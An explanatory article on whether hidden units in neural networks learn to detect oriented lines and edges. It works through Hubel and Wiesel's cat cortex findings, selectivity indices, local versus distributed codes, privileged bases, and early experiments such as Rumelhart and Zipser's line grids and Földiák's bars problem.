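# Hidden units that detect oriented lines and edges, and whether neural networks learn them

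## What it means for a unit to detect an oriented line

An artificial neural network that processes images consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. The first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, the last produces the network's output, and the units in between are called hidden units. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network does what its designers want, but nobody assigns a task to any individual hidden unit. When researchers inspect the hidden units of a trained network, they often describe some of them as detectors, such as one that responds to a vertical line at the upper left or one that responds to an edge tilted by 45 degrees. They have done so since the 1980s, from small networks trained on grids of horizontal and vertical lines to the large vision transformers of 2026.

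Researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain units that detect features such as a vertical line at a particular place, or whether this is only a convenient way to describe them. Lines and edges make a good test case because they are easy to draw and a single angle describes their orientation. LibreTexts' *Oriented Edge Detectors in Primary Visual Cortex*, a textbook chapter, describes oriented edges as the most obvious statistical regularity in the images that fall on the retina, so a system that learns from images might well come to respond to them. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "detect" and "local" in more than one sense.

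### Weights, receptive fields and a worked detector

A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. If the inputs are pixels, the weights have the same layout as the image and can be displayed as a small picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares such a unit to a template, because its output rises as the stimulus comes closer to the pattern of weights. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that affects it, together with the pattern of weights over that part.

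Take a unit that receives a patch of nine pixels through these weights:

```
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
```

Suppose a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark pixel as 0. A vertical line through the middle column is multiplied by the three weights of 2, so the sum is 6. If the line moves one pixel to the left or right, it is multiplied by three weights of −1, and the sum is −3. A horizontal line crosses all three columns, so its sum is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 in any row. The table includes some other patterns and gives the ReLU output for each sum, without a bias and with a bias of −4.

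| Pattern in the patch | Sum | After ReLU | After ReLU, bias −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line, middle column | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Vertical line, one pixel to the side | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal line, any row | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal line, corner to corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine pixels bright | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge: middle and right columns bright | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One bright pixel in the centre | 2 | 2 | 0 |

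The unit's response therefore depends on both the orientation and the position of a line. It is an oriented detector in the ordinary sense because it responds much more to a line of one orientation than to others. However, different images can produce the same response. An edge twice as bright as the one in the table also gives a sum of 6, and so does a single central pixel three times as bright. The bias keeps the unit from responding to weak partial matches, but a strong partial match can still produce the same response as a faint perfect one.

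A line can appear anywhere in an image, and a detector for one position will miss it at all the others. Convolutional networks therefore apply the same set of weights at every position, which produces an array of responses, one for each position. Researchers call the shared set of weights a channel. On a 28 by 28 pixel image, a 3 by 3 filter fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and all 676 copies use the same nine weights. In a fully connected layer, each unit has its own weight for every pixel, so 676 units would have 529,984 weights, and training would have to produce the vertical detector separately at each position.

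The designer of a convolutional network limits each first-layer unit to a small patch of the image. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with vision transformers, a newer design that mixes information from the whole image from the first layer on. A small receptive field is therefore evidence about learning in a fully connected network, but not in a convolutional one. Orientation is evidence about learning even in a convolutional network, since nothing in the design of its filters favours stripes over blobs or noise.

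### Oriented cells in the cat's visual cortex

The idea of an oriented detector came from neurophysiology. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to record from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They stimulated the eye with small bright and dark spots, which were known to work well for cells in the retina, but the cortical cells did not respond. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) describes one cell that they recorded from for nine hours. They made no progress for the first three or four hours. Then, as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into the apparatus, the cell began to fire rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow fell within a narrow range of orientations.

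Their first paper on the subject, Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), went through eleven rewritings. The fuller account came three years later, when Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, reported on 303 cells. They classified 233 of these as "simple". A simple cell had distinct regions where light raised its firing and regions where light suppressed it, with straight, parallel boundaries between them. In one common arrangement a narrow excitatory strip lay between two inhibitory flanks. The best stationary stimulus for such a cell was a slit of light that just filled the strip, and a turn of more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. (For 117 of the 233 they relied mainly on moving stimuli, so they knew the layout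 of those fields less surely.)

The strip and its two flanks are laid out like the worked filter, and the cells behaved much as we would expect from the arithmetic. According to Hubel, the response generally dropped sharply when the line was moved sideways, parallel to itself. A line at 90 degrees to the best orientation had no effect anywhere in the field, and neither did diffuse light. Excitation and inhibition cancelled, as they do where the table shows zeros.

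The other 70 cells, which Hubel and Wiesel called "complex", also preferred one orientation but responded to the line over a much wider area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions. In a neural network, a unit that pools one channel's responses over neighbouring positions would behave similarly. Its response would indicate the line's orientation but only its approximate position. Hubel and Wiesel also proposed that each simple cell adds up signals from cells whose round receptive fields lie along a straight line. They warned readers not to take the diagram of either scheme literally.

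Researchers usually describe the shape of these receptive fields with a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades out from its centre. In formula, the weight at each point is

cos(2πf·x′ + φ) × exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²),

where x′ is the distance from the centre measured across the stripes and y′ the distance along them. The number f sets how closely the stripes are packed, and σ how far the pattern extends before it fades. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways. At φ = 0 a bright stripe runs through the centre, which suits a line; at φ = 90 degrees a boundary between bright and dark runs there, which suits an edge. Mohan and colleagues use this formula in the opposite role, to generate the test images that they show to a network.

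A Gabor filter that fits a receptive field well describes the field but doesn't explain how it arose, and other formulas can describe it similarly well. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* compares derivatives of a bell-shaped curve with Gabor filters as models of the same cells. The row −1, 2, −1 is, apart from its sign, the simplest numerical version of a second derivative.

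### Tuning curves and the selectivity index

An experimenter can study a unit's responses, rather than its weights, by showing it lines or striped gratings at a series of orientations and plotting the response against the angle, which gives the unit's tuning curve. LibreTexts reproduces a typical tuning curve from a cortical cell that responds most to a vertical bar and gradually less as the bar tilts to either side.

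For comparing thousands of units one needs a single number, and the usual choice is an orientation selectivity index. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, recommend a version built from vectors. Each response becomes an arrow whose length is the response and whose direction is twice the stimulus angle. One adds the arrows, measures the length of the total, and divides by the sum of all the responses:

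index = |Σ R(θ)·e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ).

The angles are doubled because a line rotated by 180 degrees is the same line. With doubled angles, 0 and 180 degrees point the same way, and perpendicular orientations point in opposite directions and cancel. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one of the tested orientations and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. For lines through the centre of its patch, the filter in the worked example gives 0, 0, 6 and 0 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees (with 0 as horizontal), so its index is 1.

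Another unit might have responses of 2, 4, 6 and 4 at the same angles, which double to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The two arrows of length 4 cancel, and the arrows of length 2 and 6 leave a remainder of 4. The responses add up to 16, so the index is 4/16 = 0.25. Subtracting the smallest response from all four before computing the index gives 0, 2, 4 and 2. The remainder is still 4, but the sum falls to 8, so the index rises to 0.5 even though the unit has not changed.

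Both conventions are in use. Mohan and colleagues subtract the minimum because a network unit's activity can be negative and the formula requires non-negative responses. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* tests model units at 36 orientations and does not subtract the minimum. In animal experiments, researchers commonly subtract the cell's response to a blank screen instead. Other indices compare only the responses to the best orientation and the one at right angles to it. For the same four responses, the difference divided by the larger response is (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67, and the difference divided by the sum of the two is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Mazurek and colleagues advise readers to check which index a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

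Subtracting the minimum response can make a unit seem selective when it barely distinguishes one orientation from another. For a unit with responses of 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.1, the index is about 0.005 without subtraction and 0.5 with it, the same as before. Noise can also inflate the two-orientation indices. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation preference, added random variation, and obtained 0.58 on such an index, because the procedure always takes the largest response as the preferred one. A high index is therefore informative only together with the size of the response and the convention used to calculate the index.

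### One unit for each feature, or many

A well-tuned unit could still be part of either a local or a distributed representation. The standard definitions of these terms come from a chapter by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). A local representation uses one computing element for each thing, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each thing, and each element helps represent many things.

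In their chapter, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart consider a dot on a flat surface, with one group of units recording its horizontal coordinate and another its vertical coordinate. This works for one dot, but two dots activate two units in each group, and the activity doesn't show which horizontal value belongs with which vertical value. They call this the binding problem. Similarly, a network with separate units for orientation and place could not tell a vertical line on the left and a horizontal one on the right from the reverse arrangement. Units like the worked filter avoid this problem because they respond to a combination of orientation and place.

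Representing conjunctions takes many units if each unit covers one small, separate combination of properties. With k properties to record, the accuracy of such a code grows only as the kth root of the number of units. The chapter instead proposes coarse coding, in which each unit responds over a broad zone, the zones overlap, and the set of active units identifies the feature. The accuracy of this code depends on how often the set of active units changes as a feature moves along a straight path. The set changes whenever the path crosses the boundary of a zone, and the path crosses every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. For n zones of radius r in k dimensions, accuracy is therefore proportional to n × r^(k−1). A line in a flat image has two position coordinates and one orientation coordinate, so doubling the radius makes the code four times as accurate. In six dimensions, doubling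 the radius makes it 32 times as accurate.

If several features fall within one zone, however, the pattern becomes ambiguous. The chapter's rule of thumb is that a zone should be about as wide as the distance between features that are present together. Coarse coding also works only where neighbouring features should have similar effects on the rest of the network.

Four units at one place might prefer 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, each with the broad tuning curve of the earlier example. A vertical line would then produce responses of 2, 4, 6 and 4. A horizontal line would also activate all four units, so only the pattern of responses identifies the orientation. The code is distributed, even though each unit has a preferred orientation and could fairly be described, on its own, as tuned to that orientation. Finding oriented detectors in a network therefore does not by itself show that the network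 uses one unit for each line.

A second confusion comes from the word "localised". Some writers use it for a code in which one unit stands for one thing, and others for a receptive field that covers only a small part of the image. The two properties are independent. A unit that responded to the digit 3 wherever it was written would belong to a local code but have a receptive field as large as the image. The four broadly tuned units just described have small receptive fields, but their code is distributed. It is safer to call a small receptive field *spatially confined* and to keep *local* for codes. The same difficulty arises in the 1986 chapter's explanation of how its proposal fits with the evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs. Rumelhart and McClelland's volume describes the representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", meaning that separate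 modules handle separate kinds of thing and the code within each module is distributed.

### Whether a unit's axis is special

A more basic doubt is whether individual units are the right things to examine. We can treat a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A feature such as "vertical line here" might lie along one of these axes, in which case a single unit detects it, or it might equally lie along a direction that combines many units.

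In a network without nonlinear functions, what each hidden unit responds to is arbitrary. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) give the simplest case, a network that multiplies its input x by weights W₁ and the result by weights W₂. One can apply any rotation O to the middle layer's activity and reverse the rotation in the next weights without changing the output for any input, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. The middle units then respond to quite different things.

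If the middle layer has two units, with sums v for a vertical line and h for a horizontal one, we can replace them with two mixed units, (v + h)/√2 and (v − h)/√2. Neither mixed unit is an oriented detector, but without a nonlinear function the next layer can recover v and h exactly. With a ReLU on each unit, a vertical line in the right place (v = 6, h = 0) gives mixed outputs of 4.24 and 4.24, and a horizontal one (v = 0, h = 6) gives 4.24 and 0, since the ReLU sets the negative value to 0. Suitable weights in the next layer can still turn these results back into "6 vertical" and "6 horizontal". For a horizontal line one pixel out of place (v = 0, h = −3), both original units output 0. The mixed units output 0 and 2.12, which the same weights turn into "3 vertical", though there is no vertical line. The directions the units occupy matter because the nonlinear function acts on each unit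 separately.

Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network's design makes the units' own axes different from arbitrary combinations of them. They say a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it. A network may need to represent more features than it has units. If the features seldom occur together, it can give each one a direction almost at right angles to the rest, with some interference between them. They call this superposition. In one of their small models, five features share two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A unit in such a layer responds to several unrelated things, so calling it a detector for any one of them would be misleading.

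Several experiments help show how strong the incentive is in practice. Brown and colleagues took a convolutional network that classified small photographs with 92 per cent accuracy and applied a random rotation to the sums in a layer just before the nonlinear function. They then froze that layer and retrained the layers after it, but this did not restore the lost accuracy. When they rotated the layers in succession, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had never been trained. Rotating the first few layers, where oriented detectors usually appear, did less harm. The axes may matter less there, or it may only be that later layers can use almost any set of early features.

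In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to reproduce their input images, but applied the nonlinear function along a chosen set of slanting directions instead of along the units' own axes. After training, the activity clustered around the chosen directions and showed no preference for the units' axes. This is good evidence that activity favors an axis because of the nonlinear function, at least in small networks from which Bird had removed other possible causes. Bird adds that clustering over a whole set of images suggests a local code but does not prove one.

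Another test is to train the same network twice. According to *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), image classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights resemble each other more closely along their own units' axes than after a random rotation, so the axes are not arbitrary. But when Brown and colleagues paired the units of two such networks as well as they could, the match was far from perfect, even after they made the networks 32 times as wide. Individual units seem to carry some meaning, but two training runs need not produce units that detect the same things.

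### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers who say that a unit detects an oriented line can support the claim in four ways, and the ways do not always agree.

The quickest way to check whether a unit detects an oriented line is to look at its weights. If they form a bright stripe between dark flanks, or fit a Gabor filter closely, the unit adds up its inputs as in the worked example. This check is straightforward only for units that receive pixels directly, because a deeper unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units. Oriented weights also don't determine how selective the unit's response will be. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* describes three types of network trained on a million patches of natural images. All three learned oriented, Gabor-like weights, but the type whose units compete to account for the image had units that responded more selectively to gratings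 than those in the other two.

Measuring the response avoids that problem and works at any depth, but the result depends on the stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, spent hours showing spots to a cell that responded to edges. An experimenter who tests a unit only with gratings will learn its preferred orientation but may miss that it responds more strongly to something else.

A unit's response may vary reliably with the orientation of a line even though the rest of the network makes no use of that response. To find out whether the network uses it, one has to examine the unit's projective field, which is the pattern of connections from the unit to the units it feeds. If a later unit for corners receives strong positive weights from a vertical and a horizontal detector at the same place, the network is using them as line detectors.

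The last approach is ablation, which means switching the unit off and seeing what the network then does worse. A loss of accuracy on everything shows that the unit mattered, but not necessarily as a line detector. The evidence is much stronger if the network begins to confuse vertical lines with lines of other orientations at one place and is otherwise unharmed. Even if nothing gets worse, the unit may still contribute to detecting a line, because in a coarse code its neighbours can narrow down the orientation without it.

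## Small networks trained on grids of lines and letters

The earliest experiments with lines are also the easiest to check, because the networks have only a few dozen inputs and a reader can inspect every weight and work out every response by hand. David Rumelhart and David Zipser published theirs in 1985. They gave their networks unlabeled images and looked at which features the hidden units came to detect. Rumelhart and McClelland reprinted the paper in their 1986 volume.

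### Units that compete

Their method, competitive learning, divides the hidden units into clusters. Every unit in a cluster receives the same inputs and adds up its weights for the bright pixels. The unit with the largest sum outputs 1 and the others output 0. All the weights are positive, and each unit's weights add up to 1. Only the winning unit learns. It gives up a fraction g of every weight and spreads the total evenly over the pixels that are bright in the current image, so the weight on pixel i changes by

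Δwᵢ = g × (cᵢ/n − wᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 for a bright pixel and 0 for a dark one, and n is the number of bright pixels. The winner's weights move a little closer to the image, so the unit becomes more likely to win that image again, along with others that share pixels with it. If all the images have the same number of bright pixels, each weight settles at a value proportional to how often its pixel is bright when the unit wins.

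Rumelhart and Zipser obtained spatially confined receptive fields by training a network on 24 images, each showing two adjacent bright pixels on a 4 by 4 grid. In a cluster of two units, each unit won the pairs in one half of the grid after 400 presentations. In a cluster of four, three units won compact square regions and the fourth won two separate patches. According to their analysis, the most stable division minimises the sum of B/N over the units, where N is the number of pairs a unit wins and B is the number of cases in which it wins one pair but loses another that overlaps it. Compact regions have short borders and therefore a small B. Nothing in the connections indicates which pixels are neighbours, so the spatial layout came entirely from the images, in which neighbouring pixels were bright together.

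The next images were pairs of letters on a 7 by 14 grid. When trained on the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, a cluster of two units became a letter detector. In some runs, one unit won whenever the first letter was A and the other whenever it was B. In other runs, the units divided the pairs by the second letter. A cluster of four units trained on the same pairs developed one unit for each pair. The number of units the designers provided therefore determined whether a unit stood for a letter or a whole two-letter "word". Looking at the weights alone could be misleading, because units that distinguished the first letters also had substantial weights on the pixels of the second letter. These weights were about equal in both units and had no effect on which one won.

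Rumelhart and Zipser ran another letter experiment and later used an idea from it for lines. When shown single letters, a pair of units grouped A with E and B with S, because those shapes overlap most in the font. Rumelhart and Zipser then added a second letter, putting an A after A or B and a B after S or E. The units now grouped A with B and S with E, and they kept this grouping when shown only the first letter.

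### Twelve lines on a 6 by 6 grid

For the line experiments, Rumelhart and Zipser used twelve images on a 6 by 6 grid, six showing a single full-length vertical line and six a single full-length horizontal line. Ideally, one unit of a pair would win all the vertical lines and the other would win all the horizontal ones. They recognised that no choice of weights can produce this result, because every pixel lies on exactly one vertical and one horizontal line.

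The proof takes a few steps. Let V₁ to V₆ be the sums that a unit computes for the six vertical lines, and H₁ to H₆ its sums for the six horizontal lines. Adding up the six V values counts each of the 36 weights once, and so does adding up the six H values. Therefore

V₁ + … + V₆ = H₁ + … + H₆.

Suppose the unit fires when its sum exceeds a threshold θ, and it fires for every vertical line and no horizontal one. Each V is then greater than θ, so the left side is greater than 6θ. Each H is at most θ, so the right side is at most 6θ. The two sides are equal, so this is impossible. Exchanging "vertical" and "horizontal" gives the same contradiction. Two competing units also fail, because the one with the larger sum wins, which makes the pair equivalent to a single unit with a threshold of zero whose weights are the differences between the two units' weights.

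Each of the two units responded to three vertical and three horizontal lines, so the output contained no information about orientation. The learning rule groups images that share pixels. Two horizontal lines share no pixels, but a horizontal line shares one with every vertical line.

This mixed division is stable because each unit responds more strongly to its own lines than the other unit does. A unit that wins three vertical and three horizontal lines settles at a weight of 2/36 on the nine pixels where its lines cross, 1/36 on the eighteen pixels that lie on just one of them, and 0 on the other nine. Each of its lines then gives it a sum of 9/36 and gives the other unit 3/36. If one unit won all the vertical lines and the other all the horizontal ones, both would have a weight of 1/36 on every pixel, and every line would produce a tie.

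The more useful division that Rumelhart and Zipser had thought a cluster might settle on doesn't last either. One unit would have won columns 1, 2 and 4, and the other columns 3, 5 and 6. Horizontal lines would then have gone to either unit at random, and a unit in a higher layer could have compared several such clusters. But a horizontal line initially gives both units a sum of 1/6, and whichever unit wins it moves weight onto that line, which makes the same unit more likely to win it the next time.

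They therefore added a teaching pattern, as they had done with the letters. They widened the grid to 12 by 6 and showed the twelve lines in the right half. The left half showed its leftmost vertical line whenever the line on the right was vertical, and its top horizontal line whenever the line on the right was horizontal. Two units now separated the orientations perfectly, but only by responding to the left half. Both units had the same weights on the right half, and they responded at random without the teaching pattern.

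With four units in the cluster, by contrast, two units divided the vertical lines and the other two divided the horizontal lines, three lines to each unit. They kept this division after Rumelhart and Zipser removed the teaching pattern. In the right half, a unit for three vertical lines has weight only on those three columns, so each of its lines covers six weighted pixels. Each horizontal unit has weight on only three pixels of such a line, and the other vertical unit has weight on none.

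Finally, they built a network with three levels: the grid, two clusters of four units, and a top cluster of two units. One top unit learned to respond to every vertical line and the other to every horizontal line, and these units also worked without the teaching pattern. Each line activates one unit in each middle cluster, and the top units group lines whose pairs of active units overlap. The two middle clusters therefore had to divide the lines differently. In one run, the top and bottom horizontal lines activated the same unit in the first cluster but different units in the second. If both clusters had divided the lines the same way, the vertical lines would have formed two sets of three with no active unit in common, and nothing would have led the top units to group the two sets together.

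Each middle unit could fairly be called a detector of either vertical or horizontal lines, but none represented a single line. The two active units together identified the line more precisely than either did alone, a small example of coarse coding. The experiment shows that hidden units, if there are enough of them, can retain the distinction between vertical and horizontal once it is present in the statistics of the images. It doesn't show that competitive learning discovers orientation, because the teaching pattern supplied that distinction.

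### Two solutions built by hand

One can also solve the line task by choosing the weights by hand, and two ways of doing so are worth comparing. Both use ReLU units and an output unit that sums their responses and signals "vertical" if the total is above a threshold.

The first solution has six hidden units, one for each column. Each unit has a weight of +1 on the six pixels in its column, a weight of 0 on all other pixels, and a bias of −2. A vertical line gives the unit for its column 6 − 2 = 4 and every other unit 0 − 2 = −2. A horizontal line crosses each column once, so it gives every unit 1 − 2 = −1. The ReLU turns the negative values into 0.

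The second solution has two hidden units and no bias. Unit A has weights of +1 on columns 1, 2 and 4 and −1 on columns 3, 5 and 6. Unit B has the same weights with the signs reversed. A horizontal line crosses three positive and three negative columns, so both sums are zero. A vertical line gives +6 in one unit and −6 in the other.

| Line | Six column units | Total | Units A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
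| Vertical, column 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 6, 0 | 6 |
| Vertical, column 2 | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 6, 0 | 6 |
| Vertical, column 3 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0, 6 | 6 |
| Horizontal, any row | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks classify all twelve lines correctly, but only the first has a local code, with one unit for each vertical line. In the second, columns 1, 2 and 4 produce identical activity, so the hidden layer preserves a line's orientation but loses most of the information about its position.

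Both solutions depend on the nonlinear ReLU. Without it, A and B would always cancel, and the six column units would give the same total for every line, as the proof requires.

If an experimenter tested unit A with lines through the middle of column 1, it would appear to be a perfectly tuned vertical detector. Its projective field would fit that conclusion, since the unit excites the output for "vertical". But unit A would not respond if the experimenter repeated the test in column 3. Ablation would also distinguish the two networks. Switching off one of the six column units causes the network to misclassify one vertical line, whereas switching off unit A causes three errors.

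The second solution works with any six nonzero column values that add up to zero, not only +1 and −1. A vertical line then gives six times its column's value, which is positive in one of the two units, and a horizontal line gives the sum of all six values, which is zero. There is therefore a continuum of two-unit solutions, and if training depends only on whether the answers are correct, there is no reason for it to favor the six line detectors over any of these.

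### Backpropagation and the T-C problem

As Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), nothing in competitive learning ensures that the hidden units develop features suited to a particular task. Their alternative, backpropagation, starts from the errors in the network's output. For an output unit with activity o and target t, the error signal is

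δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o).

The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the smooth, S-shaped function that each unit applies to its summed input. A hidden unit has no target, so its error signal comes from the units it feeds. It is the sum of their error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight, times the hidden unit's own slope. Each weight then changes by the product of a small constant, the receiving unit's error signal and the sending unit's activity. After many small changes, the hidden units usually help the network produce the right answers, but the rule doesn't make it more likely that a person could name what each one does.

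Rumelhart and colleagues list the distinction between vertical and horizontal lines among the tasks on which backpropagation succeeded, without describing the hidden units. They give much more detail about a related task, which was to distinguish a T from a C:

```
T:  # # #      C:  # #
      #            #
      #            # #
```

Each shape consists of five squares and can appear in four orientations. The distances between pairs of squares don't distinguish the two shapes, because both have the same set of distances. A network has to combine information from at least three squares at once to tell them apart.

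The hidden units formed a two-dimensional grid, and each received input from a 3 by 3 patch of the image. Rumelhart and colleagues kept the weights the same across all the hidden units by adding up the changes that backpropagation prescribed for each unit and applying the total to every unit. We would now call this hidden layer a single channel of a convolutional network. One output unit, connected to the whole grid, had to produce 1 for a T and 0 for a C. Training took about 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns.

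Different runs of the same network produced different receptive fields, of which Rumelhart and colleagues describe four.

| Receptive field | Effect of a T | Effect of a C |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-surround | One unit turns on | No unit turns on |
| Vertical bar | One unit's sum reaches +2 | No sum exceeds +1 |
| Diagonal bar | 5 units turn on | 3 units turn on |
| Compactness | 21 units turn off | 20 units turn off |

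The centre-surround field has a weight of +2 in the middle and −1 on each of the eight surrounding pixels. When the middle lies on the free end of a T's stem, only one other square of the T falls on the surround, and the sum is +1. Every square of a C has at least two others next to it, so the sum is never above zero. With a suitable bias, only one unit in the grid responds to a T, and none responds to a C. Rumelhart and colleagues call this the most local of the four solutions.

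For the vertical bar, weights of +1 down the middle column and −1 on either side reproduce the reported sums. When a T lies on its side, its crossbar is vertical and contributes +3, and one square of the stem contributes −1, for a sum of +2. In an upright T, the two squares of the stem contribute +2. The vertical spine of a C contributes +3, but the arm at each end contributes −1, so the sum is only +1.

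In the diagonal solution, the output unit has to distinguish five active units from three. No single active unit is enough to identify a T, because a C also activates units of the same type.

The compactness detector has negative weights everywhere and a positive bias, so it is on by default and turns off when any part of a shape falls within its patch. A 3 by 3 patch touches the shape if its middle pixel lies on the shape or next to it, diagonals included. The number of units that turn off therefore equals the area of the shape plus a border one pixel wide. This is 21 pixels for the T and 20 for the more compact C, and the output unit relies on that difference of one. Rumelhart and colleagues describe this as a truly distributed representation.

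The compactness detector was also the most common solution. They attribute this to how training usually begins. At first the hidden units are as likely to increase the output unit's error as to reduce it, so the error is smallest when the output stays near 0.5. The quickest way to keep it there is to turn the hidden units off with negative weights from the input. Some of these weights become positive as the network learns the distinction, but most stay negative. If so, the compactness detector is common because of the path that training took as well as the demands of the task.

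Two of the four receptive fields were oriented, even though the task required the network to treat all four orientations of a shape alike. The other two had no preferred orientation, although the networks had the same design and training images. Learning this task can therefore produce either kind of receptive field, and an observer could not have told which kind a network contained from its good performance alone.

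Ablation could also be confusing here. Suppose the compactness units are strictly on or off, and we turn one off permanently. A C elsewhere in the image turns off 20 others, which brings the total to 21, so the output unit mistakes the C for a T. Disabling one unit would therefore cause errors over most of the image, although that unit does the same job as every other. In the centre-surround network, losing one unit would affect only a T whose stem ended at that unit's position.

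Rumelhart and colleagues concluded from their simulations that there was "very little tendency for localist representations to develop". They thought the pattern of activity over the hidden units was usually what mattered, and that this was especially likely when a network had more hidden units than the task required. They made the remark about a network that added two numbers from 0 to 3, written in binary. Two hidden units are enough for this task if they represent the carried digits, but the network often failed to find that solution until it had a third unit.

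One hidden unit in the three-unit network was on when neither number was odd, and another was on when the sum was less than two. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the third unit's behaviour as more complex, but the activity they list for all sixteen additions shows that it was on exactly when the sum was less than four. The code was distributed, because no unit stood for a particular sum. Each unit's meaning can still be stated briefly, so a distributed code is not always hard to interpret.

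### Several bars at once

All the line experiments so far presented one line at a time. In 1990 Peter Földiák trained a network on images that could contain several, and his task became a standard test known as the bars problem. Spratling (2012), in *Unsupervised learning of generative and discriminative weights encoding elementary image components*, gives the usual specification. Each image is 8 by 8 pixels and can contain any of 16 bars, eight horizontal and eight vertical. Each bar is present with probability 1/8, independently of the others. A pixel is on if at least one bar covers it, so two crossing bars don't make their shared pixel brighter.

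An image contains two bars on average, and about 12 per cent of images are blank. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of bars. A single winner-take-all cluster would need a separate unit for each combination, whereas a network with a unit for each bar needs only 16, provided that several can be active together.

Földiák's network had 64 inputs and 16 output units, according to *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)*, a set of Japanese lecture notes on self-organising networks (伊達, 2005). It learned without labels or a teaching pattern. A later version of the notes (伊達, 2007) gives its three learning rules. In the formulas below, xⱼ is the value of pixel j, yᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 if not, and α, β and γ are small constants.

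- The weight qᵢⱼ from pixel j to unit i changes by β·yᵢ(xⱼ − qᵢⱼ). This is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens connections between elements that are active together.
- The inhibition between units i and j changes by α(yᵢyⱼ − p²). This is anti-Hebbian learning, which makes units inhibit each other more if they are often active together.
- The threshold of unit i changes by γ(yᵢ − p). It rises if the unit is active in more than a fraction p of the images and falls if the unit is active less often.

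After 1,200 presentations, each unit had come to detect one bar.

The probabilities help explain this result. Each pixel is on in 15/64, or 23 per cent, of the images. If it is on, another pixel in the same row or column is on 59 per cent of the time, while a pixel that shares neither its row nor its column is still on only 23 per cent of the time. Hebbian learning strengthens a unit's weights from pixels that tend to be on together, so a unit that begins with a slight preference for one bar gradually gains weight along the whole bar.

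The other two rules keep the units from learning the same thing. Suppose p is 1/8, the frequency of each bar. Two units that detected the same bar would be active together in 1/8 of the images, eight times the target of p² = 1/64, and the inhibition between them would grow until one of them stopped responding to it. A unit that responded to either of two bars would be active 23 per cent of the time, which is above p, so its threshold would rise. One unit for each bar meets both targets exactly, because each bar appears with frequency p, independently of the others.

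If two units can only be on or off, meeting both targets makes them statistically independent. Harpur, in a thesis on neural networks that learn without labels, expresses independence as zero mutual information, meaning that knowing the state of one unit doesn't help predict the state of the other. Two of the mixed units in the hand-built solution could not be independent if several bars were present, because one would be off whenever the other was on.

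Földiák's network has a local code for individual bars, but its code for whole images is distributed, because an image with three bars activates three units and each unit helps represent thousands of images. The image code is also sparse, meaning that only a few units are active at a time. According to Scholarpedia's *Sparse coding*, local codes are simple and easy to decode, and they let a later layer associate an item with a response in a single trial without disturbing what it has stored about other items. In the bars problem, a later layer would have these advantages for individual bars without needing a unit for every image.

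Földiák's second experiment showed that the local code also depended on the images. He trained the same kind of network, again with 16 output units, on 82 characters from a computer font, shown one at a time as often as they occur in an English text. According to 伊達, the network represented these characters with only 48 different patterns, each with zero to four active units. The letters k, B, R and F all produced the same pattern, with two active units. More frequent characters tended to have patterns with fewer active units. The characters carried 4.34 bits of information on average and the patterns 4.22, so the network lost little information by merging characters, and most of the merged characters must have been rare.

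This network learned a distributed code, in which no unit stood for a single character. Letters share strokes without being combinations of independent parts, and there were far more characters than units. The bars were independent, and there was exactly one unit for each, so the same learning rules produced a local code for them.

### Later results on the bars problem

Later methods solve the original problem almost perfectly. Spratling used a network of 24 units that jointly represent the image, with each active unit suppressing the inputs it already represents. He trained it 25 times with different starting weights and training images, and all 16 bars had their own unit in every run. He also reports perfect or near-perfect scores for several earlier methods, both on this version and on an easier one with 5 by 5 pixels.

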